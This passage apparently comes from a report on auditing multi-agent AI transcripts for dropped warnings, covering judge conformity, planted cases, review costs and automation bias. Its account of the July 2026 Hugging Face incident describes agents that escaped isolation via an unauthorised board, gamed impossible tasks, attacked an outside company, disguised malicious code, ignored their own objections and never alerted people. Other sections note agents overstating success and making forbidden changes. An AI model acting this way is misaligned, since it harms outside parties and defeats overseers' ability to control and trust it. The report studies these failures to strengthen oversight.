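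0.13*p* > 0.18(1 − *p*), or *p* > 58%.

This calculation applies to notes that always contradict the judge's first verdict, as they did in the experiment. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so the warning may work less well against the more varied messages in a real transcript.

Asking a model to reconsider after it has been swayed is less effective. When Hu and Qu told Qwen2.5-7B to think independently, it restored 44% of the verdicts it had changed.

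### Hiding names and vote counts

An operator could also remove the agents' names and any vote totals from the transcript so that they can't influence the auditor. *The Bystander Effect* provides some indirect evidence for doing this. In one test, swapping the order of two named reviewers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%, although the reviewers and their opinion stayed the same.

But removing names would probably leave much of the problem. Brown and colleagues found that even a claim with no named source had a substantial effect, and Hu and Qu's earlier work showed that models often adopt a wrong answer simply because the prompt repeats it. An operator would also have to merge repeated replies, so that "the tests pass" appears once instead of three times.

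The auditor can't use such a shortened transcript throughout, because it must establish that the same agent raised and withdrew the warning. Neutral labels such as "Agent 1" are enough for this. Judging whether the warning was correct requires only the claim and the relevant code or documents. A separate call could do this without the discussion, so no majority would be visible.

### Recording a judgement before the discussion

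Another option is to ask the auditor about the claim before showing it the discussion, though it may still change its answer afterwards. Wang's models could see their first estimates when somebody challenged them, and many still changed those estimates. A visible first answer didn't help every model in Ni and Zou's experiment either.

The first judgement is still useful because the operator can compare it with the second. If the auditor first writes that billing reads tax_region but accepts the agents' approval after reading the discussion, a person should look at the case. Hu and Qu suggest, but did not test, a similar safeguard for panels, which gives less weight to votes that change sharply after the models see a shared message.

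### Choosing a different model family

Kohli's results give little support for using an auditor from another company to get an independent opinion. Errors by judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than errors by judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When he kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes on MNLI fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

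Using an auditor from a different model family can still help with other biases. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict less often than Opus 4.7 on two sets of tasks where Sonnet had done the work being judged. Brown and colleagues suggest Sonnet may have favoured its own work. An auditor with that bias could be too ready to accept a decision by copies of itself.

Resistance to pressure probably matters more than which company made the model. In *The Bystander Effect*, simulated reviewers never changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by more than two points, but in experiments by Brown and colleagues, a single note reversed some of its correct verdicts. Resistance in one test is therefore a poor guide to resistance in another, and operators should test an auditor on transcripts like their own.

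### Planting cases with known answers

During normal use, an operator can check whether an auditor yields to the majority by mixing test transcripts in with the real ones. Some would contain a correct warning that an agent dropped after its peers disagreed, and others a mistaken warning that an agent was right to drop. The auditor should not be able to tell the test transcripts from the real ones.

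Planted cases show how often an auditor fails, though they don't make it more resistant to the majority. Using only a few can be misleading. An auditor that finds all 20 planted warnings could still be missing up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If it finds all 100, the limit falls to about 3%. These limits apply only to warnings that are as hard to find as the planted ones.

The same planted cases can also show whether a panel is worth running. The formula for effective votes depends on when each auditor was wrong, and the operator can tell this from planted cases. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 questions, so a few dozen cases would probably not be enough.

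## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

The experiments described so far tested auditors on short texts, single runs and small groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used AI auditors on a real incident involving more than a thousand agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit.

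In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

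### Objections that agents kept to themselves

The investigators had the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages. Agents often recognised in that reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. When the attack began, 533 agents had already spent four hours or more on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

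One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Neither reason answers the concern, because an attack isn't authorised by the task being impossible or by peers having joined. The agent didn't post its objection before joining, so the other agents had nothing to respond to, and this doesn't count as a dropped warning.

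At least one agent refused to take part. It concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away, but the report does not mention any message warning the others. Another agent decided not to use a credential that would have let it shut down Hugging Face's servers, because of the "huge ethical risks" (the investigators' paraphrase), but it carried on with other parts of the attack.

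It is unclear how common such objections were. Wijk and colleagues had a model check only 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents knew they were out of scope. These came from an early set that OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the attack, so agents that stayed out of it were probably underrepresented. The 90% figure also leaves up to 53 agents that did not join quickly. Some of them may have objected, while others may have been busy with something else.

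### Objections that agents posted

Agents sometimes objected on the message board, and in one case the objection worked. An agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent reasoned that the email would amount to manipulating a real person and posted a veto, which the first agent obeyed. The veto came from 38148C, which was also the name of one of the leading agents in the attack, so an agent could object to one step and still support the rest.

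The first agent had asked for objections and waited for an answer. Another agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None did, and the agent went ahead. An auditor should not count such silence as agreement, since few agents could have read the message in time. In a third case, an agent that found a private key in a log used the board to call for urgent containment, but the report does not describe what happened next.

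Agents also gave in to pressure from their peers. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had already lost its chance of a passing score and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted in its reasoning that its "gut" was against going ahead, but decided to do so anyway. The investigators did not confirm whether it ran the experiment.

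This resembles Agent 1's withdrawal in the release review, but KAM1196A was worried about its own score, not about harm to anyone else. Its peer also gave a reason that would have outweighed the worry if true, so an auditor applying the earlier test would mark the objection as answered. But the reason was false, because OpenAI was not running the check that the agents expected to disqualify them. An auditor should therefore verify the reply as well as the concern.

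No agent is known to have reported its concerns to a person. A search of all the transcripts flagged ten cases in which an agent seemed to consider doing so. Three to six of these were real, and none of those agents followed through. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents instead posted their concerns on the message board, which they treated as an authority.

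OpenAI's staff had received an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. That decision would not appear in any agent's transcript, so an operator that wants to know what happened to a warning also needs records of how its own staff responded.

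### Whether agents joined because others had

Participation in the attack began to climb when one agent showed that it could work, and rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours. *The Hugging Face cascade*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the attack as a chain reaction in which agents joined because they saw others doing so. But the demonstration also gave agents a reason to join regardless of how many others had joined.

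The investigators had AI analysts label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
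| Resetting the software they had been told to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These labels suggest that most agents joined because they expected to gain something useful, and that fewer joined mainly out of loyalty to the group. But the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and Hu and Qu's experiments showed that models rarely mention social pressure when they explain their choices. The agents may also have expected the attack to be useful because their peers had told them it would be.

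Replays without the peers' messages could help separate these explanations, but the investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers had no access either. The figure of over 90% therefore measures how many agents took part, and nobody knows how many would have done so without seeing others join.

### Why nobody knows how many warnings were dropped

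Wijk and colleagues did not count the warnings that agents raised and later dropped. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people, helping peers and alerting humans, but none for dropped objections. None of the seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to let them investigate mentioned objections, although one covered the agents' reasoning in general.

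The message counts don't fill this gap. A program sorted messages mainly by how they began, and it put vetoes in a "coordination" category of 3,810 messages, along with plans, pauses and task assignments. It put warnings in a group of 37,386 messages that also included greetings, replies and status updates. Even a separate count of either word would have been misleading, because agents used vetoes to manage shared files and used some warnings to tell newcomers what to avoid if they wanted to cheat successfully.

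The investigators also had a model rate messages by how much they changed the behaviour of the agents that read them. This is a sensible way to find out what drove the attack, but it would give a low rating to a warning that every agent ignored, which is the kind of message an audit for dropped warnings would need to find.

Still, the records contained most of what a count would need. By their last visit, the investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and had matched many messages to the agents that read them. An auditor could use such links to check whether an agent that objected in private also told the others, and which of them saw the objection.

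The order of events was harder to establish because the transcripts did not record when each action took place. Without those times, an auditor can't tell whether an agent gave up an objection before or after a peer replied. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test over-represented parts of the transcripts with many known times, and estimates elsewhere could be off by hours. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so an auditor could not assume that every recorded action was genuine.

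### How three people audited 1,300 transcripts

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at only a million tokens each, the transcripts would have taken 65,000 hours to read.

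The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed teams of further agents. A typical search had four stages:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5.
2. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest.
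3. That agent returned to some of the transcripts for context and wrote a report with the most notable cases.
4. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. They could ask OpenAI for higher usage limits to speed up the AI's reading, but they had no similar way to speed up their own.

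The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits for running the model, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered analyzing the message board and repeated work on earlier, smaller sets. The total does not include the investigators' time.

The investigators spent much of the investigation getting the right transcripts. They started with about 80 and had about 285 by their second visit. To check whether these were enough, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for their authors. They found three of the 15, and OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

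For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. Any auditor with a separate copy of the messages can run this check. It is particularly useful when looking for objections, because a set of transcripts chosen for signs of an attack may leave out agents that objected and took no part.

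The investigation still covered only part of the incident. Almost all the transcripts were from July 7 to 13, but OpenAI's report dates the agents' first unexpected communication to May. If agents had objected to such message boards when they first found them, the investigators would not have seen those objections.

### Analysts that took the agents' side

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review it, the second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

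The second analyst treated the approval of fellow attackers as if it were permission. The case fits the experiments in which AI judges deferred to a claimed expert or a reported consensus, but the investigators did not measure how often this happened. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in comments published in The Indian Express.

This bias could distort a count of dropped warnings in either direction. A credulous analyst might miss a dropped warning by accepting a weak excuse as an answer to an objection. It might also present a passing doubt as a serious ethical concern, making agents seem more reluctant than they were. The investigators worried that their analysts had described the agents' reasoning too charitably, which could also affect the findings on ethical hesitation.

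The analysts also made more obvious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. In the search for agents that considered alerting a person, only three to six of the ten flagged cases were real. Nobody measured the search's recall, so the transcripts could contain more such cases.

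Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysts created another problem, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the analysts would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change in future investigations.

The investigators accept that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading times support this for searching every transcript, but not for checking the cases the search finds. To check a case, a person could read the agent's objection, the messages around it and the agent's next few actions rather than millions of tokens, and would not have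 to rely on an analyst's account of why the agent went ahead.

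## Choosing cases for human review and estimating the cost

The Hugging Face investigators could pay for AI to read more, but their own time was limited. An operator that audits ordinary transcripts faces the same limit on a smaller scale, because a person has to check the cases the AI auditor flags, most of which are likely to be false alarms.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an operator audits 10,000 transcripts and 4.6% of them contain a correct warning that an agent dropped. This is close to the rate at which the medical audit flagged suppressed minority views, a related failure. The auditor flags 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other transcripts. That makes 368 of the 460 real cases and 954 of the 9,540 others, so only 28% of the 1,322 flags are correct.

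For a share of real cases π, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the precision is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most. The last column is based on a person spending 15 minutes on each flag.

| Assumption changed | Flags | Real cases among them | Share real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,322 | 368 | 28% | 330 |
| Real cases: 1% instead of 4.6% | 1,070 | 80 | 7% | 268 |
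| Recall: 95% instead of 80% | 1,391 | 437 | 31% | 348 |
| False alarms: 5% instead of 10% | 845 | 368 | 44% | 211 |
| False alarms: 1% instead of 10% | 463 | 368 | 79% | 116 |

The false-alarm rate has the largest effect on the workload. Halving it saves 119 hours and loses no real cases. Improving recall hardly changes the hours but finds 69 more dropped warnings, so an operator should not give up much recall for a shorter list.

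When real cases are rarer, the number of flags barely falls and almost all of them are false. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much rarer than 4.6%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to read 8,600 transcripts of people using coding agents. In a public collection, the judges found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of transcripts and weakening oversight in 1.9%. In transcripts from Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. If dropped warnings occurred in 0.1% of transcripts, only eight of the example auditor's 1,007 flags would be real, and a person would spend about 31 hours reviewing flags for each real case found.

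### A formula for the cost

The cost of an audit has three main parts, for reading, replays and human review:

cost = *NTp* + *FkCp* + *Fhw*.

*N* is the number of transcripts, *T* the number of tokens in each, and *p* the price per token. *F* is the number of flags, *k* the number of replays per flag, and *C* the number of input tokens per replay. A person spends *h* hours on each flag at an hourly cost of *w*.

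| Part | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 transcripts of 200,000 tokens, at $4 per million input tokens | $8,000 |
| Replays | 1,322 flags, 40 runs each, 50,000 tokens per run | $10,576 |
| Human review | 1,322 flags, 15 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $19,830 |

The formula leaves out the work of setting up the audit and the text that the models write, which providers usually price separately. Prices vary widely between models, so the $4 is a placeholder for the operator's own rate. Each additional pass over the transcripts, for example to look for a different problem, adds $8,000. Repeated passes over much longer transcripts helped raise the cost of the Hugging Face investigation to roughly $400,000.

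Transcript length is just as uncertain. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes transcripts that each fill dozens of pages. Those would be perhaps a tenth as long as the ones in the example and cost a tenth as much to read.

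Fifteen minutes per flag may be too little. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), paid participants checked whether single sentences were true and completed about 13 to 25 an hour. Reviewing a dropped warning takes more work, because the reviewer has to read several messages and then find the relevant code. The experts who labelled the Who&When logs needed about 27 minutes per log. At that speed, 1,322 flags would take about 595 hours.

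### Why a consistent auditor can still be wrong

To use these formulas, an operator needs to know the auditor's recall and false-alarm rate. Running the auditor twice and comparing the results provides neither, because it can repeat its mistakes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports results from 2,160 simulated conversations in the benchmark tau2-bench, in which an agent handled a customer's request to an airline or a shop and could change the company's database. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, assessed every conversation twice and repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key, in only 56.2% of conversations.

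The judge was far too lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. In one of them, a customer asked for a cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow. The agent cancelled the booking anyway and the conversation ended politely, so the judge passed it.

The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdicts. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark matched the human labels for task correctness in 81.8% of cases and the judge in 58.4%. The sample included 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and 55 in which it had done everything right. Im then tested stronger judges on the full text of these conversations:

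| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the company's policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule with no model | 0 | 2 |

The rule only compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. Someone has to specify in advance whether a change is expected, and the rule can't tell whether an expected change was the right one. An audit for dropped warnings could still use a similar rule. Once a model has recorded the concerns in a transcript, a program can flag every release that went ahead while a serious concern was still open.

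GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it marked 73% of the correct conversations as failures. An auditor with that false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 6,900 of the 9,540 transcripts without a dropped warning, and checking them would take more than 1,700 hours. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result shows why an operator should remeasure false alarms after every change to the auditor's instructions.

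### Reviewing cases in stages

An operator can reduce the cost by using an expensive model only on the transcripts that a cheap one can't rule out:

1. A program or a cheap model discards transcripts that almost certainly contain no dropped warning.
2. A stronger model reads the rest and traces each concern.
3. Replays test whether the other agents' replies caused the withdrawal in the most serious cases.
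4. A person reads the evidence and decides.

Existing tools support the early stages. Some *Transect* scanners extract information from a transcript's structure without calling a model, and others call one. *Analysis Plans* explains that Docent, Transluce's software for analysing transcripts, can similarly use a fast query to select or group transcripts before a language model reads the results.

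Searching for words such as "warning" would be even cheaper, but it would miss too many concerns. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes agents that refused parts of a task. Their wording varied between models, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The wording of concerns probably varies at least as much. For example, Agent 1's message about the deleted column contains neither "warning" nor "risk".

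In the following example, a cheap model at $0.40 per million tokens keeps 95% of the real cases and 25% of the others. A stronger model at $4 reads the 2,822 transcripts the cheap model kept and flags 85% of the real cases among them. The last two columns differ in how many of the cheap model's false alarms the stronger model also flags.

| | One pass | Two stages, 10% of false alarms repeated | Two stages, 40% repeated |
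|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI reading | $8,000 | $3,058 | $3,058 |
| Flags for people | 1,322 | 610 | 1,325 |
| Real cases among them | 368 | 371 | 371 |
| Hours of review | 330 | 152 | 331 |

Both versions save money on reading, but only the one with few repeated false alarms saves human time. Kohli's judges often made the same mistakes, so an operator should measure how often its own two models do. The stronger model should not see the cheap model's verdict, because it could be swayed by it, as happened with the supposed expert's note in the experiment by Brown and colleagues.

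Shortening the transcripts for the cheap model would also save money, but it could cut out the warnings the audit is looking for. In part of Im's experiment, a model checked each database change before it happened, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected a valid change to an order five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950.

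A case should stay on the list whatever its replay shows. Even if Agent 1 would have dropped its warning without its peers, the release still had a serious fault that nobody acted on. A replay gives some evidence about the cause, but it costs $8 per case in this example, so it makes sense to run one only when the cause matters.

### When a model should hand a case on

A staged audit needs a rule for when to accept a model's verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one for models that judge which of two AI responses is better. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

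Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues measured it indirectly. They gave the judge model a few examples of one person's choices and asked for a verdict, then repeated this with examples from other people. They treated confidence as low when the verdicts differed.

The method sets the threshold using about 500 cases with human labels. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating how often the judge might disagree with people on new cases. Suppose that 300 labelled cases are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 30 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. If the operator wants at least 90% agreement, this threshold is too low. The method stops at the lowest threshold that still meets the target.

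On a collection of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 matched people's choices 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80% agreement, a combination of GPT-4 and two cheaper models gave a verdict on 77.6% of cases and cost 78.5% less. With a target of 85%, a similar combination gave a verdict on 60.9% of cases and cost only 34.5% less. People also agreed with each other less often on the cases left without a verdict.

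These models are old, and comparing two responses is much easier than tracing a warning. The target also works poorly for rare events. If only 4.6% of transcripts contain a dropped warning, an auditor that never flags anything agrees with people 95.4% of the time, which would meet a 90% target. An operator should therefore set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain only about 23 real cases, so the operator would have to add planted ones.

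### Deciding which cases to read first

Reviewers with 100 hours can read only about 400 of the 1,322 flagged cases. They should rank the cases by the chance that the concern is correct multiplied by the cost of ignoring it, because ranking by the auditor's confidence alone can waste time on minor concerns. For example, a concern that is 90% likely to be correct and would cost $500 if ignored has an expected cost of $450. One that is 30% likely to be correct and would cost $100,000 has an expected cost of $30,000, so it should be reviewed first.

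Irreversible actions need separate treatment because the timing of the review matters. A person who sees Agent 1's warning before the release can stop the column from being deleted, but a monthly audit can only help prevent the next failure. An operator could therefore hold irreversible actions while a serious concern is open and leave everything else for the regular audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends individual approval for high-stakes decisions and lighter supervision for the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that automated monitoring should direct people's limited attention, while a named person remains responsible for the verdict.

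### Checking transcripts that nobody flagged

In the example, the auditor misses 92 real cases among the 8,678 transcripts it doesn't flag. A real operator wouldn't know how many cases the auditor missed and would have to estimate the number from a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

Suppose reviewers check 300 unflagged transcripts and find three dropped warnings. That 1% rate suggests about 87 missed warnings and a recall of 81%. But with only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 251 missed warnings, so recall could be between 59% and 95%.

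These checks are also slow, because the reviewer doesn't know where to look. At 250 words a minute, reading a transcript of 200,000 tokens takes about ten hours, so reading 300 of them would take 3,000 hours. A faster option is to sample from the concerns that the auditor recorded but did not flag. A person could check each of these in minutes and would discover when the auditor had mistaken a withdrawn concern for an answered one. Reviewers would still need to read some whole transcripts, or check a list compiled by a different model, to find concerns that the auditor never recorded.

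The sample must be random, or at least have known odds of selection. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a researcher reviewed 90 of 180 transcripts, chosen partly using automatic flags, so the study limits its agreement figures to those 90. Its detector for agents that had checked their own work reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29.

Im's approach was more efficient. He grouped conversations partly by how the automatic evaluators had disagreed, sampled from those groups, and weighted the results to represent all the conversations. An auditor could likewise check a larger share of the transcripts on which two models disagree.

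In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked ten transcripts for each of three AI judges, including cases that the judge had flagged, cleared or found difficult. The paper presents this small check as a way to detect serious errors, not to measure an exact error rate. AISI recommends checking a new scanner against human labels, and having several people label the transcripts if the question is subjective.

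### How much reviewers trust an AI verdict

A human check adds little if the reviewer simply accepts the auditor's verdict, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the tool did not flag. Frequent false alarms can instead lead people to ignore the tool, which could easily happen with an auditor whose flags are 72% false.

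Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI help. When students had AI help, a detector flagged 275 of 310 chatbot replies. The students chose the same type of failure as the detector for 96% of these flags and the same severity for 81%. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

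Agreeing with the detector is fine when it is right, but the researchers counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful attacks, which suggests that many of the flags were false alarms. Some students complained that the detector reported too much, while others said it had caught problems they would have missed. The AI help as a whole raised each student's average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, so students would have succeeded less often without it.

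Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help causes the problem. Their AI model checked facts by searching the web, and they showed different groups of people different parts of its work on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right on 79.3% and 64.0%, although the second increase could be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

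Once people had more practice, showing them only the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the verdict with everything else lowered their overall accuracy. Warning them that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent the drop. In a separate study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion in 77% of cases when it was right and in 61% when it was wrong.

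Experts may be better at rejecting bad advice. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts working alone were right only 60.8% of the time when they checked claims from AI research reports. They improved substantially after examining an AI model's verdicts and reasons, and they often rejected verdicts that were wrong. Permanently hiding the verdict from a reviewer could therefore deprive them of useful information.

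### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer can benefit from the auditor's verdict without starting from it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it, although they prefer systems that don't require this. For the release review, the screen could show the evidence in this order:

1. Agent 1's original message about tax_region and billing.
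2. The replies, in full and in their original order.
3. The message in which Agent 1 approved the release.
4. The billing code as it stood that evening. The reviewer now records whether Agent 1 dropped the warning and whether the warning was correct.
5. The outcome, including the error message from the failed billing run. The reviewer can revise the judgement about correctness, and the system keeps both versions.
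6. The auditor's verdict and reasons. If they differ from the reviewer's judgement, a second person reads the case.

The reviewer sees the outcome late to limit the effect of hindsight. The reviewer still knows that the auditor flagged the case, which is a hint. Mixing in some unflagged cases would weaken that hint and provide the random checks.

Some published tools have parts of this design. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI auditors looked for cheating by research agents. Their reports gave the log position, a direct quote and the severity of each finding before the final verdict. People agreed with the verdict in all 15 reports they inspected, but some of that agreement could reflect trust in the auditors, who wrote the reports. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes reports that cite every run behind each claim, so a reviewer can go back to the original text. In the study of overeager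 agents, the reviewer used Docent to read each transcript without seeing the AI judge's verdict.

### Whether counting dropped warnings rewards stubborn agents

An operator that counts dropped warnings may start choosing or training agents to have fewer of them. Agents could then improve their scores by refusing to give up mistaken objections, or by never raising any. In this invented example, three agents each review the same 200 releases, 20 of which contain a serious fault:

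| Agent | True warnings raised | True warnings dropped | True warnings kept | False concerns kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 18 | 0 | 18 | 60 |
| Ordinary | 16 | 3 | 13 | 5 |

Most operators would probably prefer the ordinary agent even though it drops the most warnings, because the silent agent is useless and the stubborn one raises more than three false concerns for every true warning it keeps.

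False objections can lead to wrong decisions. In Im's experiment, the model that rejected a valid order five times was part of a system meant to prevent forbidden changes, and the system eventually blocked the order. With GPT-4.1 as the shop's agent, the decision about whether to change the database went from right to wrong in 17 conversations when the system was on, and from wrong to right in four. This difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests, but the system also did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

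Reporting all four columns would make these strategies visible, but the operator would have to check some of the concerns that agents kept as well as those they dropped. Invented objections would appear as false concerns, and silence as faults that nobody raised. Planting faults would make both easier to count. But an agent trained on such a score might learn to recognise planted faults, so it is safer to keep the audit's results out of training.

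Some objections can't be checked, and an operator may not want one of them to block a release. The operator could then record concerns separately from votes. Agent 1 could approve the release because the other agents support it, while its concern stays open until someone answers it. The engineer on duty would receive a summary that reads "Approved, 5 of 5. One open concern: billing still reads tax_region."
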